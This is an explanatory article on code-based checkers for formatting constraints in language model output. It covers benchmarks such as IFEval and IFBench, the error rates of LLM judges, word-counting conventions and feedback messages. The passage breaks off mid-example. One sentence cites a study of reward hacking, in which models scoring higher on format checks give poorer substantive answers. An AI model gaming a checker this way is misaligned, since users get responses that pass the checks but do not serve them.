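# Using code-based checkers as feedback to make language models meet formatting constraints

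## Which formatting constraints can a program check?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in response to requests. Many requests include *formatting constraints*, which are explicit requirements for the form of the response, such as a word limit, a number of paragraphs, or a list instead of prose. Models often violate these constraints even when they handle the subject well. A short computer program can detect many of these violations exactly, and developers can use the result to correct the response or train the model.

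Suppose a user writes: "Explain why leaves change color in autumn. Use under 100 words and exactly four bullet points, and do not use commas." A model might produce this:

* Leaves look green because they hold chlorophyll, the pigment that captures sunlight.
* As days shorten, the tree stops making chlorophyll.
* Yellow and orange pigments then show through.
* Some trees, such as maples, also make red pigments.
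* The leaf finally dries and falls.

The response is 42 words long, which is within the limit, but it has five bullet points instead of four, and four commas where the user wanted none. Finding these errors requires no knowledge of botany, because a few lines of code can count the words, bullet markers and commas and compare each count with what the user asked for. A program that tests whether a response meets one constraint is called a *checker*. Research papers also use the names "verifier", "verification function" and "tool".

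A program can check *hard constraints*, such as a length, a layout or a required keyword, but not *soft constraints*, such as a tone or a style, which require a judgment of meaning. A hard constraint in this sense may be very easy to meet. One request can contain both kinds. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketing assistant whose standing instructions were to include an emoji in every suggested tweet and to admit that it didn't know about trends after early 2023. When a user asked what was trending in June 2024, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro included emojis but gave confident advice about that month. A program could confirm the emojis, but a person or another language model had to read the reply to see that the admission was missing.

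The line between the two kinds is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Even to count three paragraphs, a program needs a rule for where one paragraph ends and the next begins, and for whether a heading counts. Test sets usually state the rule in the request, for example by asking the model to separate paragraphs with a line of three asterisks or to start each bullet point with an asterisk. Ordinary users rarely give such a rule, so whoever writes the checker has to choose one.

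### The two standard sets of constraints

Most work on checkers starts from IFEval, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems for comparing models) that researchers at Google and Yale released in November 2023. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to avoid both the cost of human graders and the errors of language-model graders. The benchmark therefore leaves out requests such as "write with a funny tone", where the standard is unclear, and uses 25 types of constraint that a short Python function can test. These include all three constraints in the leaf request.

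The benchmark has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints. Zhou and colleagues attached randomly chosen constraints to simple requests and used a language model to remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words. They had the model rephrase the remaining prompts so that a good score would not depend on familiarity with one wording, then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

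IFEval became so popular that some developers generated training data from its 25 constraint types, and by 2025 even small models, with as few as two billion parameters, scored above 80%. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned those 25 types without learning to follow constraints in general. Their benchmark, IFBench, tests this with 58 new types in 300 prompts. They took the underlying requests from unreleased parts of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had people confirm that each constraint made sense for its request. The new types have seven categories: count, ratio, words, sentence, format, copy and custom. The custom category consists mostly of self-contained tasks, such as counting from 10 to 50 and printing only the multiples of 7. Another 29 types are for training.

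| Aspect of form | Example from IFEval | Example from IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Use at most N words | Make each sentence exactly N words longer than the last |
| Keywords | Include the given keywords | Put a keyword at a set position in a set sentence |
| Lists | Give exactly N bullet points | Give every bullet point at least one sub-bullet |
| Punctuation | Use no commas | Use every standard punctuation mark at least once |
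| Letters | Write only in lowercase | Start each word with the next letter of the alphabet |
| Copying | Repeat the request, then answer it | Repeat the request with its first word changed, and do not answer it |

The constraints in the IFEval column look much more like what people ask for at work. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that some of IFBench's constraints seem contrived, partly because code has to be able to test them. A low IFBench score is therefore good evidence that a model struggles with unfamiliar formatting constraints, but weaker evidence that it will fail at a common request such as a four-bullet summary.

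### Strict and loose scores

Both benchmarks report two versions of every score. For *strict accuracy*, the checker runs on the response exactly as the model wrote it. This can produce a *false fail*, in which the checker rejects a response that meets the constraint. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type make a character-by-character comparison fail.

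*Loose accuracy* allows for such cases. The scoring program makes eight versions of the response: the original, plus every combination of removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line. The constraint counts as met if any version passes. Removing the first line gets rid of openings like "Sure, here it is:", and removing the last gets rid of closings like "Hope it helps."

Loose scoring risks the opposite error, a *false pass*, in which the checker accepts a response that violates the constraint. With its last line removed, the leaf response has four bullet points, so it satisfies "exactly four bullet points" under loose scoring. (It still fails the comma constraint because all eight versions contain commas.) For this reason, Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. When Xu and colleagues ran seven open-weight models, meaning models anyone can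 download, on IFBench, the share of prompts passed was between 0.7 and 6 percentage points higher under loose scoring. Only the strict result is useful to someone pasting text into a form that cuts off at 100 words.

### One constraint or all of them

Papers also add up the results in two ways. The *per-constraint rate* is the share of individual constraints that responses meet. The *instruction satisfaction rate* (ISR) is the share of instructions, meaning whole user requests, for which the response meets every constraint. The leaf response meets one constraint of three, so it counts as one success out of three in the per-constraint rate and as a failure in ISR. The names vary from paper to paper. Zhou and colleagues use "instruction" for a single constraint, so their "instruction-level accuracy" is the per-constraint rate and their "prompt-level accuracy" is ISR.

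ISR is closer to what a user cares about, and it falls quickly as constraints accumulate. If a model meets each constraint with probability *q*, and a failure on one has no bearing on the others, then it meets all *k* of them with probability *q*<sup>*k*</sup>. For a model that meets each constraint 90% of the time:

- one constraint: 0.9 = 90%
- three constraints: 0.9³ ≈ 73%
- six constraints: 0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

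A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time still fails nearly half of all requests with six constraints. To satisfy 90% of those requests, it would have to meet each constraint about 98.3% of the time.

The formula is a reasonable first guess, although failures are not perfectly independent. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models requests with one to twelve constraints and scored every response with code. For pairs of constraints, the association between failures averaged 0.067, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means that the two always fail together. With eight constraints, the models met a given constraint about 41% of the time and met all eight only 5.7% of the time.

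Those last two figures do not fit the formula directly, since 0.41⁸ is less than 0.1%. This is probably because they are averages over models of very different ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still satisfied at least half of the requests with six constraints, while 12 of the 15 models had dropped below half by three constraints. A few strong models most likely account for most of the successes at eight.

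Xu and colleagues tested the prediction one model at a time and found it somewhat too low. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.3% of their tasks with a single constraint, so its predicted pass rate with three was about 21%, but its actual rate was 31.6%. Across their 14 models, the actual rate beat the prediction by an average of 3 points at two constraints and 6 points at three. They attribute the gap to some tasks making every constraint harder to meet, so that failures cluster in the same responses. Their selection of tasks may also have contributed, because they kept a task only if a strong model could satisfy all its constraints in at least one of eight attempts, which would tend to remove the hardest combinations.

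It is less clear whether adding constraints also makes each one harder to meet. In Vasileva's data, the per-constraint success rate starts at about 72% and falls by roughly 8% of its current value with each added constraint. Xu and colleagues saw no such decline, but they tested no more than three constraints. The effect may depend on the model. In *LIFT* (2026), a benchmark that ties constraints to particular parts of a longer document, adding constraints elsewhere in the document had little effect on the strongest models but steadily worsened the results of smaller ones.

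### Where the best models stand

IFEval no longer separates strong models. Xu and colleagues describe frontier models as near perfect on it. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, ranked first of 64 models on the LLM Stats leaderboard with a score of 95.0%.

IFBench leaves more room for improvement. In late November 2026, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page, an independent leaderboard, was 83.3%, for xAI's Grok 4.3. An earlier Grok model and MiniMax-M3 followed at 82.9%. These scores measure only form. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found that models with higher IFBench scores tended to give poorer answers to the underlying request.

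Scores also depend heavily on whether the model reasons before answering. With reasoning off, the seven open-weight models that Xu and colleagues tested on IFBench reached only 28% to 51% under strict scoring. On *ComplexIF*, turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%.

That benchmark uses 54 of IFBench's 58 constraint types and spreads one to three of them over each conversation of four to ten user turns. The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4% of tasks, and the average was 25.1%. The 14 do not include the newest models of late 2026. Sentence constraints were among the most difficult, with an average pass rate of about 20%, compared with 53% for format constraints. In 369 combined attempts, twelve of the models never produced a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order. Many misses are small.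 When asked to start each sentence with the last word of the previous one, Claude Opus 4.6 failed only because it ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light".

The same models met 90.6% of the individual requirements in the other half of *ComplexIF*, which consists mostly of soft constraints, but only 37.5% of the hard ones. Much of that gap comes from IFBench's deliberately awkward rules. Still, it shows that constraints that are easy to check can be difficult to meet. For example, a model can keep up a persona for a whole conversation but write the wrong number of bullet points.

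### What a checker is for

A benchmark runs its checkers after the model has finished and records a score. Developers can also put the same programs to work on improving the responses:

- **Feedback for revision.** A system tells the model what the checker found, for instance that the response has five bullet points and needs four, and the model writes a corrected version.
- **Guidance during writing.** A program tracks the text as it grows and steers the model's next words toward the constraint.
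- **Reward in training.** A program scores many practice responses, and the training process adjusts the model to make passing responses more likely.

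## Why not ask the model to check its own output?

All three uses depend on a correct verdict about whether a response meets its constraints. The simplest way to get one is to ask a language model, either the one that wrote the response or a second one. Researchers call a model in this role an *LLM judge*. A judge doesn't need a separate program for each type of constraint, and it can assess tone as well as length. But judges make many more errors than programs do on hard constraints, and many of these errors are false passes, which leave the violation in place.

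### Why counting is hard for a language model

A program can count words by splitting the text at each space and counting the pieces. A language model has no built-in counter, and it processes text as *tokens*, which, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A 100-word limit therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of tokens. Tokens don't correspond to letters either, which is a common explanation for why earlier models miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry".

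Tokenization only partly explains why models miscount. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a model could in principle count the *r*'s in a word by storing the number in each token and adding them up. More tokens also don't always make counting harder. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), every model counted lists of random strings more accurately than the comparison lists, although each random string took up about four times as many tokens.

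Some small models represent the correct count internally but still give the wrong answer. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five models with one to seven billion parameters to count the words in a list that repeated "apple" ten times. Two always answered 8 and one always answered 14. Venkatesh could still read the correct number from these three models' internal activity with high accuracy, even at the stage where the wrong answer formed. A late part of the network was overwriting the correct count. Putting commas between the words fixed the answer in two of the three models.

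Larger models can count further before they fail. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models without tools how many identical items a string contained. Accuracy collapsed abruptly past a limit that varied by model. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. Past the limit, some answers were off by a few items, while others were round numbers that Dai and Fan interpret as guesses.

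Across 77 comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off, the median change in the counting limit was zero. Identical items are unusually hard to count, though, because a model can't tie a note such as "42 so far" to a particular place in the string. The words of a response differ from one another, so a reasoning model could copy them out and number them. Commas and bullet markers are difficult for a different reason, which is that they are scattered among other text. When Dai and Fan mixed the items to be counted with other items, six open-weight models that answered immediately were exactly right only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts well within their limits for uniform strings.

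To check a length constraint, the model has to measure its own writing. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, collected 1,000 summaries of US government reports from three models with four to eight billion parameters. The target lengths ranged from 100 to 400 tokens. They then gave each summary back to the model that had written it and asked how many tokens it contained. The estimates were accurate for short texts, but the average error grew with length. The same happened when they asked for the length in words or sentences.

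Models that estimated length poorly also tended to miss their length targets. Of the two Qwen3 models in the study, the one with more accurate estimates generally kept closer to the requested length. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B estimated word counts more accurately than token counts, and when it summarized reports, it missed word targets by an average of 33 words but token targets by 109 tokens. Three models are too few to show that poor estimation causes poor length control, but the link is plausible because a model that misestimates how much it has written is likely to stop too early or too late.

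Newer models miss even very short targets. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) told eleven models, including GPT-5.5 with reasoning off and Claude Opus 4.8, to answer simple requests in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Together the models succeeded 49.5% of the time, and 28.9% of the time when the instruction was to avoid any number of words other than the target. The study tested writing rather than checking, but it shows that a model's output can follow a requested count only loosely. A program that counts words gives the same result however the user phrases the limit.

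### How often judges get the verdict wrong

In *Divide-Verify-Refine*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) showed three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, a response and a constraint, and asked whether the response met the constraint. Mistral-7B was right 53.1% of the time, Llama 3 8B 56.8% and Llama 3.1 8B 55.7%, which is close to guessing. They give the example of a model that writes 125 words about fashion under a limit of 100 and, when asked to check the response, replies that it has 85 words and satisfies the constraint. Methods in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer depend on such checks.

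Stronger judges also miss many violations. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIFBench, a benchmark of 820 cases, each with a writing request, a response and a label. In 391 cases the response satisfies the whole request, and in 429 it violates at least one constraint. Every request combines hard constraints, such as a word count, with soft ones about topic or tone.

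They tried five ways of checking these responses with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the plain version, the judge saw two worked examples and then gave a verdict on the whole request. In another, an automatic optimizer rewrote the prompt so that the judge listed the constraints and checked them step by step. In a third, three copies of the model, each with a different role, debated until they agreed.

The other two approaches split the request into individual constraints and combined the verdicts with a logic solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements. In the version without code, GPT-4.1 judged every constraint itself. In the full system, GPT-4.1 wrote a short program to check each hard constraint and judged only the soft ones itself.

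The main measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of approved responses that were correct with the share of correct responses that the checker approved.

| Checking method with GPT-4.1 | F1 score | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 69.1% | 347 (42.3%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| Judge with optimized prompt | 67.1% | 41 (5.0%) | 173 (21.1%) |
| Three judges in debate | 78.9% | 117 (14.3%) | 60 (7.3%) |
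| Separate judgments and solver, no code | 84.0% | 81 (9.9%) | 49 (6.0%) |
| Code, judgments and solver | 94.8% | 23 (2.8%) | 18 (2.2%) |

The percentages for false passes and false fails are shares of all 820 cases. The plain judge approved 347 of the 429 violating responses (81%). Its F1 score is hardly better than the 64.6% a judge would get by approving everything. The optimized prompt removed most of the false passes but made the judge reject 173 correct responses. Debate gave a better balance but still produced 177 errors.

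The last two rows isolate the effect of code. Replacing GPT-4.1's judgments of hard constraints with programs raised the F1 score by 10.8 percentage points and cut the errors from 130 to 41. The version without code was particularly weak on word counts. Su and colleagues observed that GPT-4.1 tends to estimate the number of words instead of counting them as a program would. Switching from the plain judge to separate judgments with a solver also raised the score, by 14.9 points.

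The plain judge's false-pass rate might be lower in everyday use. Su and colleagues created violations by taking responses that satisfied a request and changing the request so that the responses no longer satisfied it. Some of these failures are subtle, such as a response with the right topic and tone that narrowly misses an exact word count. An obvious violation, such as a 300-word answer to a request for 50 words, should be easier to catch.

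In all 23 false passes that remained in the full system, GPT-4.1 changed the response while copying it into the checker, and the changed text met the constraints. Dai and Fan saw a similar weakness in two models, which both made errors after a few hundred items when copying long strings into a tool call. A developer can avoid this by having ordinary software pass the response to the checker instead of the model.

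Code can make checking worse if a weak model has to organize it. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the full system scored 37.3%, compared with 66.6% for the plain judge. GPT-4o-mini confused hard and soft constraints in 508 of the 820 requests, and sometimes tried to verify that a text was about education by searching for the word "education".

### Where judges are needed, and how good they can get

Soft constraints, such as topic and tone, still need a model as judge. The full system on VIFBench uses GPT-4.1 for these, and 12 of its 18 false fails came from those judgments. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) likewise uses GPT-4o-mini to score semantic and legal requirements from 0 to 10.

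Judges aren't especially good at soft constraints, however. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared judges' verdicts on 842 instructions with reference labels, most of them from human annotators. The judges did better on numerical and format constraints than on those about style or social situation. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 score of 68.1% for identifying violations of all kinds, and GPT-5.1 had 61.0%. People who hadn't helped to create the labels scored 74.4%, so some of the cases are hard for people too. A program can replace an imperfect judge for checking length, but the practical alternative for checking tone is a person.

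Reasoning improves judges. The best plain judge on VIFBench was DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers and had an F1 score of 76.9%. It approved far fewer violating responses than GPT-4.1 did but rejected 29% of the correct ones. Adding code and the solver still raised its score to 83.9%. The same system scored 93% to 95% with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Max. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower partly because it was too strict about soft constraints.

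Special training can also narrow the gap. In *IF-CRITIC*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to check constraints. DeepSeek-R1 wrote several critiques of each response, and a series of filters selected the most reliable ones for training. Across four test sets, the trained model averaged an F1 score of 86.6%, compared with 84.9% for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini and 81.5% for DeepSeek-R1.

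Programs contributed to that result. For length constraints, Python scripts measured the relevant text, and DeepSeek-R1 used the measurements to correct its critiques. Removing this step hurt the critic more than removing any other filtering step. The critic also lost its lead on the one test set where code supplied the correct labels, identifying violations with an F1 score of 84.4%, against 90.0% for o4-mini. A good reasoning model can come fairly close to a program's verdicts, but it still makes mistakes and costs much more to run than a word counter.

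### Newer judges

Tests of 2026 models still show weaknesses. For *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 653 constraints as met, partly met or not met. With reasoning on, agreement with these labels was 80.9% for GPT-5.2, 82.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A judge that always answered "met" would have scored 85.0%, because 555 of the constraints were met. The three models did catch some failures, but model judges often accepted partly met constraints as fully met. Only about a fifth of the constraints concerned numbers or format, so the test measures judging in general more than counting.

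A judge model can also give different verdicts on the same output, whereas a word-counting program always returns the same count for the same text. When Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times at a setting that allows its answers to vary, GPT-5.2 with reasoning changed its verdict at least once for 14.7% of the constraints, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 5.2%.

None of these studies compared the newest models on the same checks with and without a code tool. A model that can run code may avoid the counting problem by writing a short program to check a response's length. The verdict then comes from a code-based checker, and its accuracy depends on whether the model wrote the right program and ran it on the exact response.

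## What does a checker compute, and what should its message say?

A checker cleans the text, counts the relevant units, compares the count with the target and composes a message for the model. The comparison takes a single line of code, but the other steps involve choices, so two careful programmers can write checkers that give opposite verdicts on the same response.

### The four steps in code

Suppose a user asks: "How do I compost autumn leaves? Use less than 35 words, exactly two paragraphs and exactly three bullet points." The model answers in Markdown, the plain-text notation that chatbots use for headings and lists:

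```
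## Composting leaves

Leaves don't need much: air, water and a nitrogen-rich partner.

- Shred them first.
- Mix in kitchen scraps:
  - coffee grounds
  - vegetable peelings
- Keep the heap damp.

It's ready in 6-12 months.
```

Three short Python functions can do the cleaning and counting:

```python
import re

def count_words(text):
    text = re.sub(r"^[ \t]*(#+|[-*])[ \t]+", "", text, flags=re.M)
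    return len(text.split())

def count_paragraphs(text):
    blocks = re.split(r"\n\s*\n", text.strip())
    return sum(not re.match(r"#|[-*] ", b) for b in blocks)

def count_bullets(text):
    return len(re.findall(r"^[-*] ", text, flags=re.M))
```

The word counter deletes the heading and bullet markers, then splits the text at spaces and line breaks and counts the pieces. It returns 32. Without the cleaning step it would return 38, because the heading marker and the five hyphens each have a space after them and would count as words.

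The paragraph counter splits the text at blank lines into four blocks, skips the heading and the list, and returns 2. The bullet counter counts lines that begin with a hyphen or an asterisk followed by a space. The two indented lines don't match, so it returns 3. The response passes all three checks.

Each checker should clean its own copy of the response, because what needs removing depends on the constraint. A word counter should ignore bullet markers, for example, but a bullet counter needs them. *MathIF* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of math problems with formatting constraints, contains a copy of IFEval's checkers, one of which tests whether a response is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data. Chatbots often put three backticks before and after JSON, which would make a valid response fail, so the checker removes them first. Loose scoring does the same kind of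 cleaning, but more drastically.

### How conventions change the verdict

The compost response passed under one set of counting rules. Under another reasonable set, it fails every check:

| Constraint | One convention | Another convention |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 35 words | Split at spaces: 32, pass | Count each unbroken run of letters and digits: 36, fail |
| Exactly two paragraphs | Count blocks of prose: 2, pass | Count everything between blank lines: 4, fail |
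| Exactly three bullet points | Count the top level: 3, pass | Count nested bullets too: 5, fail |

**Words.** The four extra words come from "don't", "nitrogen-rich", "It's" and "6-12", which each split in two at the apostrophe or hyphen. Splitting at spaces keeps them whole. According to the documentation of *Text.Word*, a word-counting module, splitting at spaces also keeps "U.S." and "1,200" whole, but fails for languages written without spaces between words, such as Chinese and Japanese, where a whole passage may count as one word. A very long answer in Chinese could then pass a 100-word limit.

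The checker's designer also has to decide whether to count words in headings. IFEval's word counter runs on the whole response, so it includes the heading's two words. A user who thinks of the heading as a label might leave them out and count 30 words.

IFEval uses two rules for dividing a response into paragraphs. One of its checkers splits the text at lines of three asterisks. Another, which also tests the first word of a chosen paragraph, splits it at blank lines. The compost response is a single paragraph under the asterisk rule.

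A checker also needs a rule for empty paragraphs. Google Research's *instructions test* (2024), a file of test cases for IFEval's checkers, shows that a separator at the start or end of a response does not make it fail. A response that ends with two separators with nothing between them does fail, even if it has the right number of real paragraphs.

**Bullet points.** IFEval's checker counts every line that starts with a hyphen or a single asterisk, however far the line is indented. It would find five bullet points in the compost response. It does not count numbered items. In the test cases, a marker with no space after it also counts, as in "-Shred them first", although standard Markdown would display that line as ordinary text.

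The rule counts a line of three hyphens as a bullet point, although Markdown displays it as a horizontal divider. It also counts a line of prose that opens with an italicized word, because Markdown marks italics with an asterisk. A response with four bullets and a divider would therefore fail "exactly four bullet points", even though a reader would see only four.

**Sentences.** ChatJS's *Word Count*, a tool that developers can add to a chatbot, splits sentences at every period, exclamation mark and question mark. A splitter like this would find four sentences in "Dr. Lee moved to the U.S. in 2019." A list of abbreviations helps but can't settle every case, because the period after "U.S." sometimes also ends a sentence.

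Such errors affect any constraint that depends on splitting text into sentences. For example, one constraint from Pyatkin and colleagues requires a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. A response with four statements and two questions meets it. But if one statement contains "Dr." and the checker splits there, it computes a ratio of 5:2 and wrongly fails the response.

For required keywords, IFEval's checker accepts a match inside a longer word, so "party" satisfies a request to include "art". For forbidden words, it matches only whole words, so in one of Google Research's test cases, a text about "Transformer" models passes although "transform" is forbidden. Both rules make a response more likely to pass, as does the language checker's rule of accepting a response when the software can't identify its language.

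A developer can avoid many disputes by stating the convention in the request, as IFEval does with its paragraph separators. When users write their own requests, a sensible default is to count what they will see on the screen. They will probably count words in a word processor, and most word processors split at spaces. If the text is going into a form with its own counter, the checker should copy that counter's rule.

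A checker can also require a response to pass under every plausible counting convention. This means using the highest count for an upper limit and the lowest for a lower limit. Some acceptable responses will fail, but in this case that only makes the model trim or add a few words unnecessarily. To pass "exactly 35 words" under every convention, the model would have to write a response for which they all give the same count, for instance by avoiding hyphens and contractions.

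### From a count to a correction

Once the checker has a count, it can work out how much the model has to add or remove. Any numerical constraint allows a range of values. "At least 40" allows 40 and above, "exactly 35" allows only 35, and "less than 35" allows 34 and below. If the count is below the range, the model has to add the difference between the count and the lowest allowed value. If the count is above the range, it has to remove the difference between the count and the highest allowed value.

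With *n* for the count and *t* for the number in the constraint, the three common wordings give:

| Wording | Passes if | Required change | Example with 36 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least *t* | *n* ≥ *t* | Add at least *t* − *n* | At least 40: add at least 4 |
| Less than *t* | *n* ≤ *t* − 1 | Remove at least *n* − *t* + 1 | Less than 35: remove at least 2 |
| Exactly *t* | *n* = *t* | Add exactly *t* − *n*, or remove exactly *n* − *t* | Exactly 35: remove exactly 1 |

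The extra 1 in the middle row is easy to forget. If the limit is "less than 35 words", a 36-word response has to lose two words, because removing one leaves 35, which is not less than 35. Zhang and colleagues print a word counter, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, that takes a maximum number of words and accepts any response up to and including it. For "less than 100 words", the system that calls this function has to set the maximum to 99. If it sets 100, a response of exactly 100 words will be a false pass.

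One function can handle all three wordings if it receives the range:

```python
def report(found, low, high, unit, rule):
    if low <= found <= high:
        return True
    if found < low:
        change = f"Add {low - found}"
    else:
        change = f"Remove {found - high}"
    return f"Found {found} {unit}, required {rule}. {change}."
```

Under the counting convention that gives 36 words, `report(36, 0, 34, "words", "less than 35")` returns "Found 36 words, required less than 35. Remove 2." The function always gives the smallest change that meets the requirement. Adding "at least" for a one-sided limit and "exactly" for an exact target helps, because a model that removes ten words instead of two still meets the limit but misses the exact target.

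When a message gives the size of a change, the model can still choose how to make it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a text about music had six sentences when the request allowed fewer than five, and the model received a message to remove at least two. The model dropped one sentence and joined two others with "and", leaving four.

### Five levels of detail

A checker can pass on all of this information or almost none of it. The response about autumn leaves at the start of this topic had four commas, although the user wanted none. These messages describe that failure in increasing detail:

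| Level | Message |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail signal | The response does not meet all the requirements. |
| Failed constraint | The response violates "do not use commas". |
| Found and required | The response has 4 commas. It should have 0. |
| Direction and size | Remove 4 commas. |
| Location | The commas are in "chlorophyll, the", "shorten, the", "trees, such" and "maples, also". |

A *pass/fail signal* reports only whether the output passed. A *feedback message* states which constraint the output violated, what the checker found, what the user required and what to change. It combines the second, third and fourth rows of the table and can also give the location of the violation.

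Zhang and colleagues compared several of these levels, and more detailed messages generally led to more successful revisions. One comparison method reported only whether the response met all its constraints, and another named the constraint that failed. Their own system reported counts and the required change, and when checking commas, it quoted the words on either side of each comma.

Each level saves the model some work. The leaf response also had one bullet point too many. With only a pass/fail signal, the model has to guess which of its three constraints it violated, and it might correct the bullets but leave the commas. Naming the constraint removes that problem, but the model still has to count, which models often do badly. The model could calculate the required change from the two numbers, but stating it protects against mistakes such as the off-by-one error with "less than".

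Reporting a fault's location is useful only when the fault is in a particular place, as with a forbidden comma, capital letter or word. Zhang and colleagues also show a lowercase checker that lists every word containing a capital. When a response is two words too long, no particular words are at fault. The checker can report how many words to cut, but the model has to decide which ones the reader can do without. Similarly, when there is one bullet point too many, the model has to decide which to remove. When a keyword is missing, there is nothing to locate, so the message should name the keyword instead.

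Quoting the neighboring words is also likely to work better than giving a position such as "character 57", which the model would have to find by counting.

### Good decisions and good guidance

A checker that returns only "true" or "false" can always be correct and still give the model little help. Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) studied the difference between correct and helpful feedback on another task in *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*. They asked models to make 100 changes to drawings written in TikZ, a language that describes diagrams in code. After each attempt, a verifier returned a score, written feedback or both, and the model could try again, up to a total of five attempts. Human raters judged how well each drawing matched the request.

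A program can't easily decide whether a drawing matches a request, so most of the verifiers relied on language models that could read images. The best of them reached an F1 score of 81.5% for recognizing perfect drawings, and their main weakness was accepting flawed ones. Two simpler verifiers help to separate decisions from guidance:

- A score-only verifier compared each drawing with versions that the human raters had marked as perfect. It was good at deciding when to stop but gave no advice.
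- A fixed-message verifier replied every time that the change had not been made and asked the model to make it. It could not recognize a success, and its advice was always the same.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash got about 75 of the 100 drawings right on the first attempt. The score-only verifier raised this to as many as 85, more than any verifier with written feedback. The fixed message lowered the result, probably because the model kept receiving requests to change drawings that were already correct.

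The weaker Qwen3-VL-30B started with 20 to 24 correct drawings and benefited more from feedback. It reached 33 to 36 with written feedback from Gemini-based verifiers and 28 to 30 with the two simpler verifiers. Reux and colleagues conclude that a verifier can be good at scoring but poor at giving feedback, or the reverse, and that developers should test the two abilities separately.

The comparison with formatting constraints is loose. The score-only verifier relied on drawings that people had already approved, which a developer wouldn't normally have. A short program can check a word limit almost perfectly once the developer has decided how to count words, so much of the remaining room for improvement is in the message.

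The message also helps only if the checker's decision is right. If the user meant three main points and the checker counts nested bullets too, it will output an instruction to remove two bullets from the compost response. The model may then delete useful advice to fix a fault that doesn't exist. A precise message makes such an error worse, because it gives the model a specific wrong instruction to follow.

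Reux and colleagues also read 138 pieces of feedback, comparing each with the drawings made before and after it. The feedback that led to perfect drawings had most or all of four qualities: it identified the problem precisely, explained what to change, covered every problem and kept to the original request.

All four apply to formatting. The fourth is easy to overlook when a separate checker handles each constraint. If the feedback is only to cut two words, the model may cut a required keyword. Including the original request in the message reduces that risk. Coverage matters too, because a checker that stops at the first comma could need four rounds to remove every comma from the leaf response.

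The models sometimes ignored correct feedback or made edits that had no visible effect on the drawing, so the checker needs to run again on the revised response.

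## Who writes the checkers, and how are they tested?

The most direct way to get checkers is to have a programmer write one for each type of constraint and keep them in a library. IFEval covers 25 types this way, and IFBench covers another 87. Zhang and colleagues used 21 types in their revision system.

A library of checkers works well as long as every request uses a constraint that is in it. This is always true in benchmarks, but users may ask for constraints it lacks, such as a list in alphabetical order or no line longer than 60 characters. Zhang and colleagues name this as a limitation of their system, which assumes a checker exists for every constraint. They also mention requests such as four bullet points with two sentences in each. Running a bullet counter and a sentence counter separately can't check this, because the sentence counter has to run on each bullet.

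Language models can write many of the missing functions. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write scripts for their 21 constraint types, 20 worked correctly. The other script tested whether a response had a title, and it failed when the title was blank. The researchers suggest generating each checker once with a strong model and saving it for reuse.

Someone still had to find the faulty script. Four published methods for generating checkers differ mainly in how they handle possible errors in the code.

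### Functions and tests that check each other

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, introduced AutoIF, which produces training data for following instructions. It needs checkers for a large number of constraints, so people can't inspect each one. It works in five steps:

1. People write 36 example constraints, such as using no words that contain the letter E.
2. A model writes more constraints of the same kind. The prompt asks for rules about format that a Python function can easily evaluate.
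3. For each constraint, the model writes a function that returns true or false, along with three test cases. A test case is a sample response and the verdict the function should give. The model repeats this step, which produces several functions and a pool of tests for the same constraint.
4. A program runs every function on every test. It keeps a function only if it runs and gets more than half of the tests right. It keeps a test only if more than half of the functions give the expected verdict. A constraint with no surviving function or no surviving test is dropped.
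5. The model reads each surviving function and writes down the constraint that the code seems to check. A smaller model compares this with the original wording, and AutoIF discards the constraint if the two contradict each other. This removes about 15% of the remaining material.

Step 4 doesn't need an answer key, but it does assume that most of the functions and tests are right. Suppose the constraint is "use less than five words", and a model has written three functions and four tests:

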